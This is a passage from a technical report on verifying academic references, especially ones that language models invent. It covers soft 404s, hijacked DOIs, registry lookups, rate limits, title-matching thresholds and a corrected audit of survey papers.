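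Publishers may also show a robot test, a login form or a cookie request before the paper. When the server sends one of these with a refusal code such as 403, the checker can see that something went wrong, but servers often send them with 200. Among the cited sources, 8.2% of the responses with code 200 were robot tests or notices that blocked access. Four sites accounted for 67% of these, and three of the four, MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer, publish academic journals. Checkers of academic references may therefore meet such pages more often than Zhang's average suggests. If a site sends the robot test before it looks up the article, a real paper and an invented one will produce the same response.

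Overall, 20.9% of the pages that returned 200 to a simple request did not contain their main content, compared with 23.2% for the cited sources. These figures are probably somewhat high because the labelling model was too strict. When a second model reviewed a sample from one part of the data, the estimate for that part fell from 25.5% to 20.0%. All the requests came from one location, and sites may treat visitors from elsewhere differently.

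Relying on status codes alone can undercount dead links. By status code, 11.8% of the cited addresses were dead. The share rose to 16.0% when Zhang added responses with a 200 code that contained an error message, a substitute page or a placeholder for an unused domain.

A checker can detect most of these pages with simple rules. Zhang's best set flagged a page if it had fewer than 930 characters of text, if the site had redirected a specific address to its home page, or if the page resembled the site's response to a random path. It caught 86% of the unusable responses in the reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. Excluding responses to random paths, which are easy to catch, it caught 79% of the unusable ones.

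Another option is to load every page in a full browser, which runs the page's scripts. This took a median of 19.7 seconds per page, compared with 1.6 seconds for a simple request. At that rate, checking 40 references takes about 13 minutes instead of one. Some pages still could not be read, because they showed the browser a robot test or failed to load in it.

### Real papers behind false references

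A link can also lead to a complete, readable paper even when the reference is false. Sometimes the model gives an invented paper the identifier of a real one. Ansari calls this identifier hijacking and found it as the main fault in 4 of the 100 fabricated NeurIPS citations and as a secondary fault in 29. One of these citations was to *Efficient few-shot learning with EFL*, by Alex Wang, Rishi Bommasani and others. No such paper exists, but the arXiv number given for it belongs to a real paper with a different title and authors. A reader who clicks the link sees a real paper on arXiv and may not check that it is the one cited.

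Invented citations with working DOIs seem to be common when a model writes from memory. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental health and looked up all 176 references. GPT-4o had invented 35 of them and supplied DOIs for 33 of those. Twelve of these DOIs (36%) did not resolve, but 21 (64%) led to unrelated articles, so a check that tested only whether the DOI resolved would have passed them.

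A DOI that leads to the wrong paper does not prove that the cited paper is invented. Linardon and colleagues found 84 references with incorrect or invalid DOIs, and 51 of them (61%) were to real works. Human authors and their software make the same mistake. In the survey papers that İlter audited, 30 references to real works had an identifier that belonged to another work. So if the identifier and the reference don't match, the next step is to search for the title.

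The hallucinated citations that are hardest to notice have the correct identifier but false details. İlter found a reference to Self-Refine, a 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, that gives the correct arXiv number but has an invented author list and adds "with GPT-4" to the end of the title. Another reference, in a survey, gives the correct arXiv number for CodeMixBench, a paper by Sheokand and Sawant, but adds two authors, alters the title and names the wrong conference. The survey lists the same two extra authors on another paper, which İlter could not find anywhere. İlter writes that looking up the identifier of such a reference "confirms the citation rather than exposing it".

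İlter classed these two citations as fabricated, but a third as a faulty reference to a real paper. The third citation has the correct arXiv number for Jing and Rahman's paper on power grid faults, but a different title and different author initials. All three would pass an identifier test, and the line between the two classes is a matter of judgement.

A false reference can be even more accurate. *Testing Our Foundations* describes one with the right title, conference and DOI. The reference names prominent computing education researchers as authors, but they did not write the paper and published nothing together that year. A reader can find the error only by comparing the author lists.

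Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, built a collection of true and false references and ran a checker that tested only whether each DOI resolved. On the main part of the collection, it caught 21.8% of the false references and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the true ones. The 21.8% depends on the mix of errors. The team made most of the false references by altering real ones, and the checker would have caught more if they had invented more DOIs. But many kinds of error in the collection leave a working DOI in place, and some references have no DOI to test.

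### The ladder of evidence

The table orders the tests by how much they establish, from whether the address responds to whether the paper supports the sentence citing it.

| Evidence | Test that provides it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The address responds | Request the page and read the status code | The page may be an error message, a robot test or another paper |
| The identifier is registered | Query the DOI registry | The identifier may belong to another paper |
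| The registered title and authors match the reference | Fetch the registered record and compare it | Nobody has seen the text |
| The text can be read | Open the full text and confirm that it is the cited paper | The paper may not support the claim |
| The text supports the claim | Read the relevant passage | The reader may misjudge it |

An existence check tests whether the cited publication exists as described, which requires matching the reference to a registered record. A support check tests whether the publication says what the citing sentence claims, which requires the text. A 200 status code alone provides neither the match nor the text. Kim and colleagues draw similar distinctions in their collection, which has separate labels for whether the DOI resolves, the title exists and the authors match.

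A reference can pass a later test without passing the earlier ones. If a publisher's site blocks the checker, the address fails the first test, but the checker can still confirm the DOI, title and authors in the registry. A reader with a printed copy of the paper doesn't need an identifier to judge whether it supports the claim.

Judging whether a source supports a claim is risky, however, unless the checker has first confirmed that it has the source's text. Zhang took 6,156 claims with a cited source and had a language model judge whether the page now at each address supported the claim. When every page returned with a 200 status counted as the source, 21.9% of the sources that had supported their claim in 2023 no longer seemed to. Excluding unusable pages reduced the figure to 5.8%. For 217 of the 274 sources that no longer seemed to support their claim, the address had returned a page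 such as an error message, a robot test or an empty shell. The model's own mistakes may explain part of the gap, but a checker that relies on the status code would flag many sound references as unsupported.

### Checking the record instead of the page

A better procedure asks the registry about the DOI and doesn't use the publisher's web page at all. It has three steps.

The first step is to check whether the DOI exists. The DOI service has an API that returns data from the registry instead of a redirect. If the DOI is registered, the API returns status code 200 and the data stored for that DOI. If not, it returns 404. A 200 here is useful evidence that the DOI exists, because the API checks the registration itself and the registry is the authority on that.

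Along with the HTTP status code, the reply contains the registry's own response code: 1 means success, 100 means that the DOI was not found, and 200 means that the DOI exists but has no data of the kind requested. A program that confuses the two sets of codes will misread the result. Errors can also occur when a DOI contains characters that have a special meaning in a web address. For example, if a DOI includes "#" and the checker doesn't encode it, a browser drops that character and everything after it, so the registry receives a shorter DOI.

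The second step is to fetch the record that the publisher deposited. *DOI Content Negotiation* explains how the same DOI can lead to either the landing page or the record. The request's "Accept" header lists the formats the program can use. If a browser asks for a web page, doi.org redirects it to the publisher, but if a program asks for citation data, doi.org redirects it to the agency that registered the DOI, such as Crossref. DataCite's *What is the best way to make a content negotiation request* gives a single command that does this for any registration agency. Because the record comes from the agency, the publisher's robot tests and paywalls don't block the request.

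For the DOI 10.1126/science.169.3946.635, the record gives the title *The Structure of Ordinary Water* with its subtitle, one author (H. S. Frank), the journal *Science*, volume 169, issue 3946, pages 635–641 and the date 14 August 1970. A reference contains the same fields, so a program can compare them one by one. A 204 status code means the agency has no description for the DOI, and a 406 means it can't supply the requested format, so neither is evidence against the reference.

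The third step is to compare the title and all the authors, since models often get only the first author right. Small differences in the title are normal, so a program needs a rule for how much to allow.

In outline, the procedure looks like this:

```
check(reference):
    if reference has no DOI:
        return "search for the title"

    answer = ask_registry(reference.doi)
    if answer is "not found":
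        return "DOI not registered: search for the title"
    if answer is an error or a timeout:
        return "not checked"

    record = fetch_record(reference.doi)    # asks for data, not a web page
    if record is unavailable:
        return "not checked"

    if the titles differ clearly:
        return "DOI may belong to another work: search for the title"
    if the author lists differ:
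        return "authors do not match: inspect by hand"
    if the titles differ slightly:
        return "possible altered title: inspect by hand"
    return "reference matches the record"
```

This outline does not label any result "fabricated", because an unregistered DOI may be a typing error. İlter also found two references with codes that the ACM Digital Library displays as DOIs but never registered. A failed request shows only that the check did not happen, so the outline lists it as "not checked" rather than "not registered".

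The program has to compare authors before it accepts a reference. In İlter's audit, the first automated pass accepted a reference as soon as its title matched the record for its DOI or arXiv number, and compared authors only for references that were still in doubt. That pass would have accepted the computing education reference, which had the right title and DOI but the wrong authors. The audit's total of 13 fabricated references may therefore be too low.

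The next table applies both tests to four references. Two list arXiv numbers instead of DOIs, but the same procedure works because arXiv registers a DOI for each paper, made from the prefix 10.48550 and the paper's number. The table shows the results to expect when the sites don't block the checker.

| Reference | What is wrong with it | Link test | Record test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, *The Structure of Ordinary Water*, 1970 | Nothing | 200: passes | Title and author match: passes |
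| Smith and Doe, *Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments*, 2021 | Invented paper with an invented DOI | Not found: flagged | DOI not registered: flagged |
| Wang, Bommasani and others, *Efficient few-shot learning with EFL*, 2021 | Invented paper with another paper's arXiv number | 200: passes | Title and authors differ: flagged |
| Self-Refine "with GPT-4" | Real paper's arXiv number with invented authors and an altered title | 200: passes | Authors differ: flagged |

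The Smith and Doe reference, one of the NeurIPS citations that GPTZero identified and Ansari classified, fails the link test only if the checker uses the DOI. The reference also had an invented web address, which would have passed the test if the publisher's site returned a soft 404 for it.

The record test also has gaps. An arXiv paper's title can change between versions, so a correct reference to the first version may not match the current record. İlter therefore compared each title with both the first and latest versions. A larger gap is that many real publications have no DOI. Kim and colleagues took most of their true references from the records of five major machine learning conferences, and only 46% had a DOI. For the rest, a checker must search the bibliographic databases by title.

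## When a real paper returns an error: blocked requests, paywalls and rate limits

A link check can also return an error for a correct reference to a real paper because the website refused the request. Refusals are common on the sites that host academic papers, so treating them as signs of fabrication will lead to false accusations against many honest authors. If publishers refuse 10% of requests, flagging every refusal in a set of 1,000 published references, roughly three of them fabricated, would raise about 100 false alarms.

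Bibliographic databases also reject requests, mainly when a user sends them too fast. This hardly matters for checking one paper's references, but anyone auditing millions of references has to plan around it.

### What each error allows a checker to conclude

According to the *Semantic Scholar API* tutorial, a 403 code means that the server understood the request but refused it. Publishers' sites usually return this code because security software has classified the visitor as a bot. Like a CAPTCHA, the refusal may come before the server looks up the article, so a 403 is not evidence for or against the paper's existence.

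A 429 code means that the checker has sent too many requests. The remedy is normally to wait and retry more slowly, but the length of the wait depends on the service. OpenAlex's *Authentication* lists three causes of a 429, which are exceeding the limit per second, using up the day's budget, and spending a new account's first dollar too quickly. A short pause fixes the first, but a spent budget resets only at midnight UTC.

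A time-out means the checker received no response within its time limit. The server may be overloaded, or a firewall may be discarding the checker's requests without replying. A failed connection can also mean the domain in the address doesn't exist, which the checker can test separately.

The page for a paywalled article usually shows the title, authors and abstract without a subscription, so the checker can confirm that the paper exists but can't read it in full. If the site shows only a login form, the checker learns nothing about the paper.

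| Response | What the checker can conclude | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 403 | The site refused the request; the reference is not checked | Look up the DOI or search for the title |
| 429 | The checker exceeded a limit; the reference is not checked | Wait, then send requests more slowly |
| Time-out or failed connection | No usable response; the reference is not checked | Try again later and test the domain |
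| Paywall showing title and authors | The paper exists, if these match the reference | Get the text elsewhere for a support check |
| Login form alone | Nothing about the paper | Look up the DOI or search for the title |
| 404 | The address is wrong or out of date; the paper may still exist | Search for the title |
| 500 or another code in the 500s | The server has a fault; the reference is not checked | Try again later |

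İlter's audit of survey papers shows why "not checked" needs its own category. The second round of searches left 23 references in that category, and İlter then judged them by hand. Sixteen were real works, seven were web pages, reports or similar material, and none was fabricated. Counting them as fabrications would have raised the total from 13 to 36.

According to DBLP's rules for crawlers, the site answers excessive requests with a 429 code and an empty document. If a program ignores the code and treats the empty document as a search with no results, it mistakenly records a real paper as missing.

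### An audit of links that models cited

Rao and colleagues tested the links that search-equipped models cite. They took 53,090 web addresses from DRBench, a collection of stored answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English, and 168,021 from three models' answers to questions that experts in 32 fields had written for ExpertQA. The ten models in their DRBench analysis have only 23,269 addresses in total, so the 53,090 probably include addresses from models they excluded.

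Rao and colleagues' checker identified itself as an ordinary browser and sent each address a HEAD request, then a GET request if the server returned 403, 405 or 501. They counted an address as "non-resolving" if it returned any code in the 400s or 500s except 403, or if the connection failed or timed out. They then searched for each of these addresses in the Wayback Machine. They called an address stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and hallucinated otherwise.

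| Model in DRBench | Addresses | Non-resolving | Stale | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
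| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

The study's headline ranges, 5–18% non-resolving and 3–13% hallucinated, come from these ten models. For ExpertQA, the study reports only the non-resolving share, which was 8.22% overall. It was 4.20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.47% for GPT-5.1 and 9.38% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By field, it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

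Of the web addresses supplied by the two deep research agents, 10.7% were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% for the eight other models. The difference comes from Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the ordinary search models.

GPT-5.1's result depends heavily on how the study treated blocked requests. Of the model's addresses, 15,273 (18.2%) led to Reddit, which restricts automated checks. The team opened some of these by hand and then counted them all as working. If it had counted them all as dead, GPT-5.1's share of non-resolving addresses would have been 26.71% instead of 8.47%.

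### Testing the refusals again in a browser

In ExpertQA, between 6.6% (Gemini) and 17.0% (Claude) of addresses returned a 403 error. Rao and colleagues attribute these errors to sites blocking robots, because most came from academic sites. ScienceDirect, the publisher Elsevier's platform, returned about 1,157, MDPI about 713, the academic network ResearchGate about 630 and Oxford University Press about 397. The share was higher in chemistry (10–22%, depending on the model) than in law (3–9%), as one would expect if publishers' sites were responsible.

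The counts don't quite fit the percentages. The eight sites the study lists account for about 3,400 refusals, but 17.0% of Claude's addresses alone would be more than 10,000. The counts may come from a smaller set, or the refusals may be less concentrated than the study suggests.

The team also released its method as a small program, urlhealth, which gives each address one of four labels:

| Label | Condition |
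|---|---|
| Live | The server returns 200 |
| Dead | The server returns 404, and the Wayback Machine has a copy |
| Likely hallucinated | The server returns 404, and the Wayback Machine has no copy |
| Unknown | Any other code, or a failed connection |

These rules are more cautious than those of the audit, which counted time-outs and server faults as non-resolving. As a result, they leave 20.1% of 29,384 distinct ExpertQA addresses classed as "unknown". To find out what was in this group, the team opened a sample of 600 in an automated browser.

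| Original response | Addresses | Page loaded | Still blocked | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 403 | 383 | 15.9% | 83.8% | 0.3% |
| 429 | 110 | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Failed connection | 65 | 21.5% | 30.8% | 47.7% |
| Other | 42 | 19.0% | 4.8% | 76.2% |
| All | 600 | 32.0% | 57.0% | 11.0% |

In the re-test, 89.0% of the unclear addresses, and 99.7% of those that had returned 403, were not dead. These figures include every address where the browser met a paywall, a robot test or a similar barrier on a working site. Only 15.9% of the 403 addresses showed their content. For the rest, nobody saw whether the page existed, and an invented address on the same site might have produced the same barrier. The re-test is good evidence that a 403 should not count against a reference, but it gives no reason to count one in its favour.

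Nearly all the addresses that had returned a 429 code loaded, which suggests that the audit had sent requests too quickly. It had run 60 to 100 checks in parallel, enough to exceed many sites' limits. Most of these addresses were on Reddit, though, so they are weak evidence about publishers. Failed connections were the most ambiguous result, since about half of those addresses were dead, but there were only 65 of them.

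### Dead links and links that never existed

The Wayback Machine helps because real pages often disappear. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that 25% of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. If the archive has a copy of a dead address, a page probably existed there, and a model or a person could have found the address rather than invented it. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent have an archived copy.

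The archive test can mistake a real page for a hallucinated one if the page has gone offline and the archive never visited it. The same mistake can happen if software added or dropped a few characters when it extracted a real address from the text. An invented address can look stale if the archive saved a soft 404 for it. If the site still sends that soft 404 with a 200 code, the address passes as live and never reaches the archive test.

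Rao and colleagues describe their hallucinated rates as lower bounds, partly because they left out the 403 responses. But unarchived real pages push the rates up, and the study does not measure how many there were. Their possible effect can be worked out. Let $S$ be the share of addresses that are stale, and $a$ the proportion of vanished real pages that the archive had saved. The share of real addresses wrongly called hallucinated is then

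$$M = S\,\frac{1-a}{a}$$

For OpenAI's deep research agent, $S$ is 6.6%. If the archive had saved 80% of the vanished pages, $M$ would be about 1.7%, roughly half of the study's 3.5% hallucination rate. If it had saved 65%, unarchived pages could explain the whole 3.5%. The result for Gemini's agent is stronger, because unarchived pages could explain its whole 13.3% only if the archive had saved as few as 28% of the vanished pages. The four OpenAI models with no stale links are the clearest cases of invention, though each had only 18 to 35 dead links.

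If a reference has a DOI, a checker can look it up in the DOI registry and doesn't need the Wayback Machine. The archive is more useful for reports, working papers and other sources that have only a web address.

### Access to the databases at the end of 2026

Checking a citation against a database record avoids the publishers' barriers, but each database has its own access rules. Crossref's *Access and authentication* describes three levels of access. Anyone can look up 5 DOIs a second or run 1 search a second. Users who include an email address can make 10 lookups or 3 searches a second, with up to three requests running at once. Subscribers to Metadata Plus, a paid service, can send 150 requests a second. A user who exceeds the limit gets a 429 error. A 403 error means Crossref has blocked the user, and waiting will not help.

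Since July 2026, Crossref has also counted requests by email address, so that heavy users can't avoid the limits by spreading requests over several computers. Crossref's *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026) warns that people who share a default address also share its limit. A checking tool that sends its developer's address with every request would therefore slow down as more people used it.

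OpenAlex lets users look up a work by its DOI for free but charges a tenth of a cent for a search, according to its *Example costs*. A free account comes with $1 of use a day, enough for 1,000 searches, and a user without an account gets a tenth of that. Users with a free account can send up to 30 requests a second. Users who need more than the free daily budget can buy credit or an annual plan. *Pricing Overview* lists plans at $5,000 a year for $20 of use a day, $10,000 for $100 a day, and from $20,000 for $200 or more.

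Semantic Scholar allows each user with an API key one request a second, although some requests can retrieve many papers at once. Users without a key share a common limit, so their speed depends on how heavily others are using the service. That limit is 5,000 requests every five minutes according to Semantic Scholar's tutorial, but 1,000 a second according to the overview of the *Semantic Scholar API*.

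Google Scholar covers much that the others lack, but it has no official interface for programs. Xu and colleagues reached it through ScrapingDog, a commercial service that fetches search pages, and Zhao and colleagues also used a third-party service. Such audits can be hard to repeat because Google can change its pages or block the service at any time.

DBLP permits automated requests but restricts them when they threaten the site. İlter, whose audit appeared in November 2026, tried to use DBLP but gave up because it blocked the requests. The arXiv title search also stopped working partway through, so İlter searched for the remaining references only in OpenAlex. An audit's coverage can therefore depend on which services are available when it is run.

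### How long a million references take

Checking $N$ references at $r$ requests a second takes at least $N/r$ seconds, assuming one request per reference. The table gives this minimum time for a million references.

| Access | A million DOI lookups | A million title searches |
|---|---|---|
| Crossref, no email address | 2.3 days | 11.6 days |
| Crossref, with email address | 28 hours | 3.9 days |
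| Crossref Metadata Plus | 1.9 hours | 1.9 hours |
| OpenAlex, free account | 9.3 hours | 1,000 days |
| OpenAlex, prepaid credit | 9.3 hours | 9.3 hours, for about $1,000 |
| Semantic Scholar, with key | 11.6 days | 11.6 days |

Real runs take longer. A Crossref user who provides an email address can run only three searches at once, so if each takes two seconds, the rate falls to 1.5 a second and the million searches take 7.7 days. Retries and second searches add to this.

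Grouping requests can save far more time than a faster connection. OpenAlex accepts up to 100 identifiers in one filtered query and charges 10 cents per 1,000 queries. A million DOIs therefore need 10,000 queries, which would cost $1, exactly one day's free budget, and could finish in about six minutes at 30 queries a second. A new account would need about 50 minutes, because OpenAlex limits how fast it can spend its first dollar. Title searches can't be grouped this way, so references without a DOI are the slow and expensive part of an audit.

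None of this is an obstacle for an author with 40 references. Even if every reference needed a Crossref search, the limit for users who provide an email address would add only about 13 seconds. But at that rate, the 111 million references that Zhao and colleagues checked would have taken about 14 months. Instead, they built a search index on their own computers from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex data. After matching and cleaning, they had to send only about 1.7 million references to the Google Scholar service.

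Crossref offers nearly 180 million records as a free 208-gigabyte download (*2026 public data file now available*, 2026). OpenAlex lets anyone download its full dataset, which contains 480 million works according to its *new features and usage-based pricing*. DBLP releases a dataset of its records, updated daily. Xu and colleagues used such a file to build their own copy of DBLP, which avoided the refused requests that İlter encountered. They also stored the result for every title they checked, which saves requests because the same well-known papers appear in many reference lists.

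A local copy has no rate limit, never returns a 403, and lets another team repeat the audit on the same data. But it can be out of date. The Crossref file stops partway through March 2026, so a paper registered in April would seem not to exist, and OpenAlex updates its free copy only once a quarter. The practical solution is to search the local copy first and send only the unmatched references to the live service. If 5% of a million references remain, the Crossref searches take under five hours instead of almost four days.

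The user also has to store Crossref's file. Crossref (2026) notes that decompressing it takes several hours, and the user must then build a search system and keep the records current. This work is worthwhile for a publisher or a research team, but not for someone checking one manuscript.

### Why publishers and databases block automated requests

Database operators say they restrict requests mainly because of the load on their servers. Crossref reports in *Announcing changes to REST API rate limits* that its API receives about a billion requests a month, three times as many as five years earlier, and has at times been unavailable to some users. Crossref expected the new limits of December 2025 to affect only about 40 users a week, who could get the same results by slowing down. Priem (2026) reports in *API keys required starting Feb 13 (and some new endpoints!)* that OpenAlex handles 1.5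 billion requests a month, and gives preventing abuse as one reason for introducing keys.

Many site operators suspect that companies collecting text for AI are behind the growth in traffic, but they often can't prove it. DBLP reported on social media that its traffic had grown about 25-fold since September 2024 and that it could not tell badly designed AI crawlers from a deliberate attack. In *Aggressive crawler bots* (2025), a discussion among people who run research data repositories, one operator describes fighting such traffic for over a year and at one point blocking all of China. A block that broad also stops legitimate readers and citation checkers in the country from reaching the site.

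Subscription publishers also have a contractual reason to block automated requests. Duke University Libraries forbids automated bulk downloading because it may breach the library's licences, and may suspend the account of anyone who does it. A researcher there may not use a program to download every paper in a reference list, even if the library subscribes to them all. Some publishers provide a separate route for programs. According to *Managing Rate Limits*, Springer Nature's basic plan allows 500 requests a day for article records, so checking a million references would take more than five years. The premium plan allows 10,000 requests a day. Access to full text depends on an agreement.

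People who write checking tools complain that these defences also block light and careful use. Anthony (2026), in *API access blocked*, asked arXiv to unblock a personal tool meant to fetch about 125 paper records a day or a week. Every request returned a 429 error, even one for a single record. Anthony had since added a five-second delay and a contact address, but admitted that an earlier faulty query had probably contributed to the block. A small tool with a fault can look much like a crawler to arXiv.

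A publisher that blocks robots from its article pages has usually deposited the title and authors with Crossref, where any program can read them, so the block rarely prevents a checker from confirming that a reference with a DOI exists. The block is a bigger problem when the reference has no DOI and the publisher's page may be the only record, or when the checker needs the paper's text to see whether it supports the claim it is cited for.

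## Extracting references and matching them to database records

When a reference has no DOI, or its DOI leads to another paper, a checker has to search for the title. To do this for a whole reference list, a program copies the references out of the paper, splits each one into fields such as title and authors, searches databases, compares the results with the reference and records an outcome. An error in copying or splitting can make a real reference look fabricated. For example, if a real title loses its spaces, the search may find no match, as it may for an invented title.

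### Getting the list out of the paper

The author's own files are the best starting point. Many authors in mathematics, physics and computer science write in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and keep their references in a file that labels every field. An entry might look like this:

```
@inproceedings{hendrycks2020augmix,
  author    = {Hendrycks, Dan and others},
  title     = {AugMix: A simple method to improve robustness
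               and uncertainty under data shift},
  booktitle = {ICLR},
  year      = {2020}
}
```

Publishers often store papers as XML, a format that labels pieces of text by their function, but the parts of a reference aren't always labelled. The ACM data used in *Testing Our Foundations* contained each reference as a line of plain text, so the researchers used a small language model to split it into fields. They used those fields only for automatic matching and based their final judgements on the original text, so that a mistake by the model would not count against an author.

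PDFs are the hardest source because they record where each character is on the page, and a program has to work out where each reference begins and ends. GROBID, a widely used program for this, often missed references when a list ran over several pages. Sakai and colleagues found that it sometimes recovered only about 10 of a paper's 50 references. They used another program, MinerU, to extract the blocks of references, then used GROBID to split those into fields. References can also break across columns. The extractor in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) compares the extracted text with an image of the page, then joins the pieces of broken entries.

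Large audits often have to mix these sources. Zhao and colleagues had LaTeX files for 60.9% of the arXiv papers they audited and used GROBID on the rest. They used XML for bioRxiv and Crossref reference lists for SSRN. More than two-thirds of the references that initially matched nothing were non-academic sources or had misread titles.

### Searching in order of cost

Most references are easy to find, so a checker can save money by trying cheap searches first. The program that Xu and colleagues built, CiteVerifier, works in this order:

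1. Look for the title among the results of earlier checks.
2. Search a local copy of DBLP, then Google Scholar through a paid service.
3. Search the general web, which may turn up technical reports and very recent papers.
4. Have a language model read the original reference again, in case the program split it wrongly, and repeat the searches.

CiteVerifier labels a reference invalid only after all these steps fail. The audit in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* searches Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar in turn, and counts a reference as hallucinated if none of them has a match. That is a reasonable shortcut for references that a model has just written, since many of them will be fabricated, but using it on published papers would be unfair to their authors. It can be inaccurate even for model output. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) used Crossref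 and Semantic Scholar to label model-written references, and its labels agreed with a hand check for only 75 of 100 references.

### Measuring how similar two titles are

Titles rarely match character for character, because authors change capitals, drop subtitles and make typing errors. Most of these checkers therefore calculate a similarity score, usually from the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. For example, the distance between "prompting" and "promoting" is 1, because one substitution turns the first into the second.

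A program finds the distance by comparing ever longer beginnings of the two texts. Let $D_{i,j}$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of text $a$ and the first $j$ characters of text $b$. Turning $i$ characters into an empty text takes $i$ deletions, so $D_{i,0}=i$, and likewise $D_{0,j}=j$. Every other value comes from three earlier ones:

$$D_{i,j}=\min\left(D_{i-1,j}+1,\; D_{i,j-1}+1,\; D_{i-1,j-1}+c\right)$$

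Here $c$ is 0 if the two current characters are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options are a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. The last value in the table is the distance $d(a,b)$ between the full texts.

Five changes matter more in a short title than in a long one, so checkers divide by the length of the longer title:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=1-\frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

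A score of 1 means that the titles are identical. The AugMix entry above gives a real example. Xu and colleagues found this title in 16 papers from three AI conferences, but it is wrong. In lower case, the two titles are:

- Cited: "augmix: a simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift" (78 characters)
- Real: "augmix: a simple data processing method to improve robustness and uncertainty" (77 characters)

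A program turns the cited title into the real one by inserting "data processing " (16 characters, including a space) and deleting " under data shift" (17 characters). The distance is 33, and the similarity is 1 − 33/78, or about 0.58. The paper is real, and the citing authors probably didn't invent the title. Xu and colleagues found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions, returned the wrong title, which is likely where the error came from.

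### Choosing a threshold

Xu and colleagues accept a reference if its best score is above 0.9, which allows a difference of about one or two words in a long title. In published papers, 0.4% of references scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of the references that models wrote.

The first figure shows that the threshold rarely rejects a reference in a published paper. The second figure, 50.3%, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmark counted a model-written reference as fabricated whenever it failed this same test, so the figure is just the benchmark's fabrication rate. Hand checks of model output are better evidence. They confirmed nearly all the rejections in one sample and all 400 accepted references in another.

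In published papers, where fabrications are rare, most low scores have other causes. Xu and colleagues extracted 2.2 million references from AI and security papers, and 0.4% of that is about 8,800. After filtering out extraction errors, they had 2,530 left to check by hand:

| What the 2,530 flagged references were | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real papers, found by further searching | 1,301 | 51.4% |
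| Websites, blogs, code and other non-academic sources | 490 | 19.4% |
| Works that nobody could trace | 603 | 23.8% |
| Real papers with seriously wrong details | 136 | 5.4% |

The team also checked 400 accepted references from these papers and found no bad ones. But that sample is too small to show that few fabrications got through, because the true rate could still be up to about 0.75%, or around 16,000 of the accepted references.

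A fixed threshold is also stricter on short titles than on long ones. "Prompting" and "promoting" score only 0.89, so one wrong letter would make a one-word title of that length fail. A 100-character title would pass with nine changes. Changing "English" to "Spanish" takes only four, so a checker could easily match a study of one language to a study of the other.

### How 17.0% became 0.14%

In January, İlter (2026) reported in *The 17% Gap* that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models and generative AI led to no identifiable publication. A reader's question prompted a second audit. İlter's correction, published in November, reported 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%, so the first figure was almost 120 times too high as a measure of fabrication.

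The first audit extracted references from PDFs. It looked for identifiers, accepted any that returned a status code of 200, and searched Crossref and Semantic Scholar for the titles of the remaining references. It classified a reference as valid if the title similarity was at least 85%, "sloppy" if it was from 50% to 85%, and a "phantom" if it was lower. Of 5,514 supposed references, 2,259 were valid, 536 were sloppy and 939 were phantoms. The other 1,780 were "unknown", including text that had lost the spaces between words during PDF extraction.

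Many of the errors began with the pattern that the program used to find DOIs:

```
10\.\d{4,9}/[-._;()/:A-Za-z0-9]+
```

The DOI pattern matches "10.", four to nine digits, a slash, and then a run of letters, digits and listed punctuation marks, stopping at a space or any other character. If the PDF extraction dropped the space after a DOI, the pattern also captured the words that followed. In one case it captured 10.1145/3544548.3581340 plus the word "URL" and the web address after it. No such DOI exists, so the lookup failed, and the audit recorded a hallucinated identifier. Of the 154 phantoms in the "broken link" group, 116 had extra text like this. Another 33 were cut short, such as "10.48550/ar", the beginning of an arXiv DOI.

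The program also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, so the 5,514 references came from the other 34. Those 16 papers had 3,079 references, a third of the total, including 9 of the 13 that İlter later judged fabricated.

For the second audit, İlter read the reference lists from the papers' LaTeX files and traced each of the 939 phantoms:

| What the 939 "phantoms" were | Number |
|---|---|
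| Real works that the new program verified | 652 |
| Real works with a faulty identifier, non-academic sources, or references not checked | 42 |
| References that İlter reviewed by hand, none of them fabricated | 37 |
| Text with no matching reference in the paper, probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines | 208 |

So the first audit flagged hundreds of real works and missed all 13 fabrications. İlter also withdrew several claims that depended on the 17.0% figure, including that it was a lower bound and the true rate might be 26.7%, and that half of all valid citations would decay within about four "generations" of surveys. The first audit had also reported a stable rate over 16 months, but the papers spanned only four and a half months.

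The new program never treats a failed lookup as evidence that a work does not exist. If no title scores at least 50%, it returns "not found" when every search has given an answer and "not checked" when any search has failed. A "not found" result does not mean that the reference is fabricated. İlter made that judgement by hand for 326 doubtful references, four of which remained unresolved.

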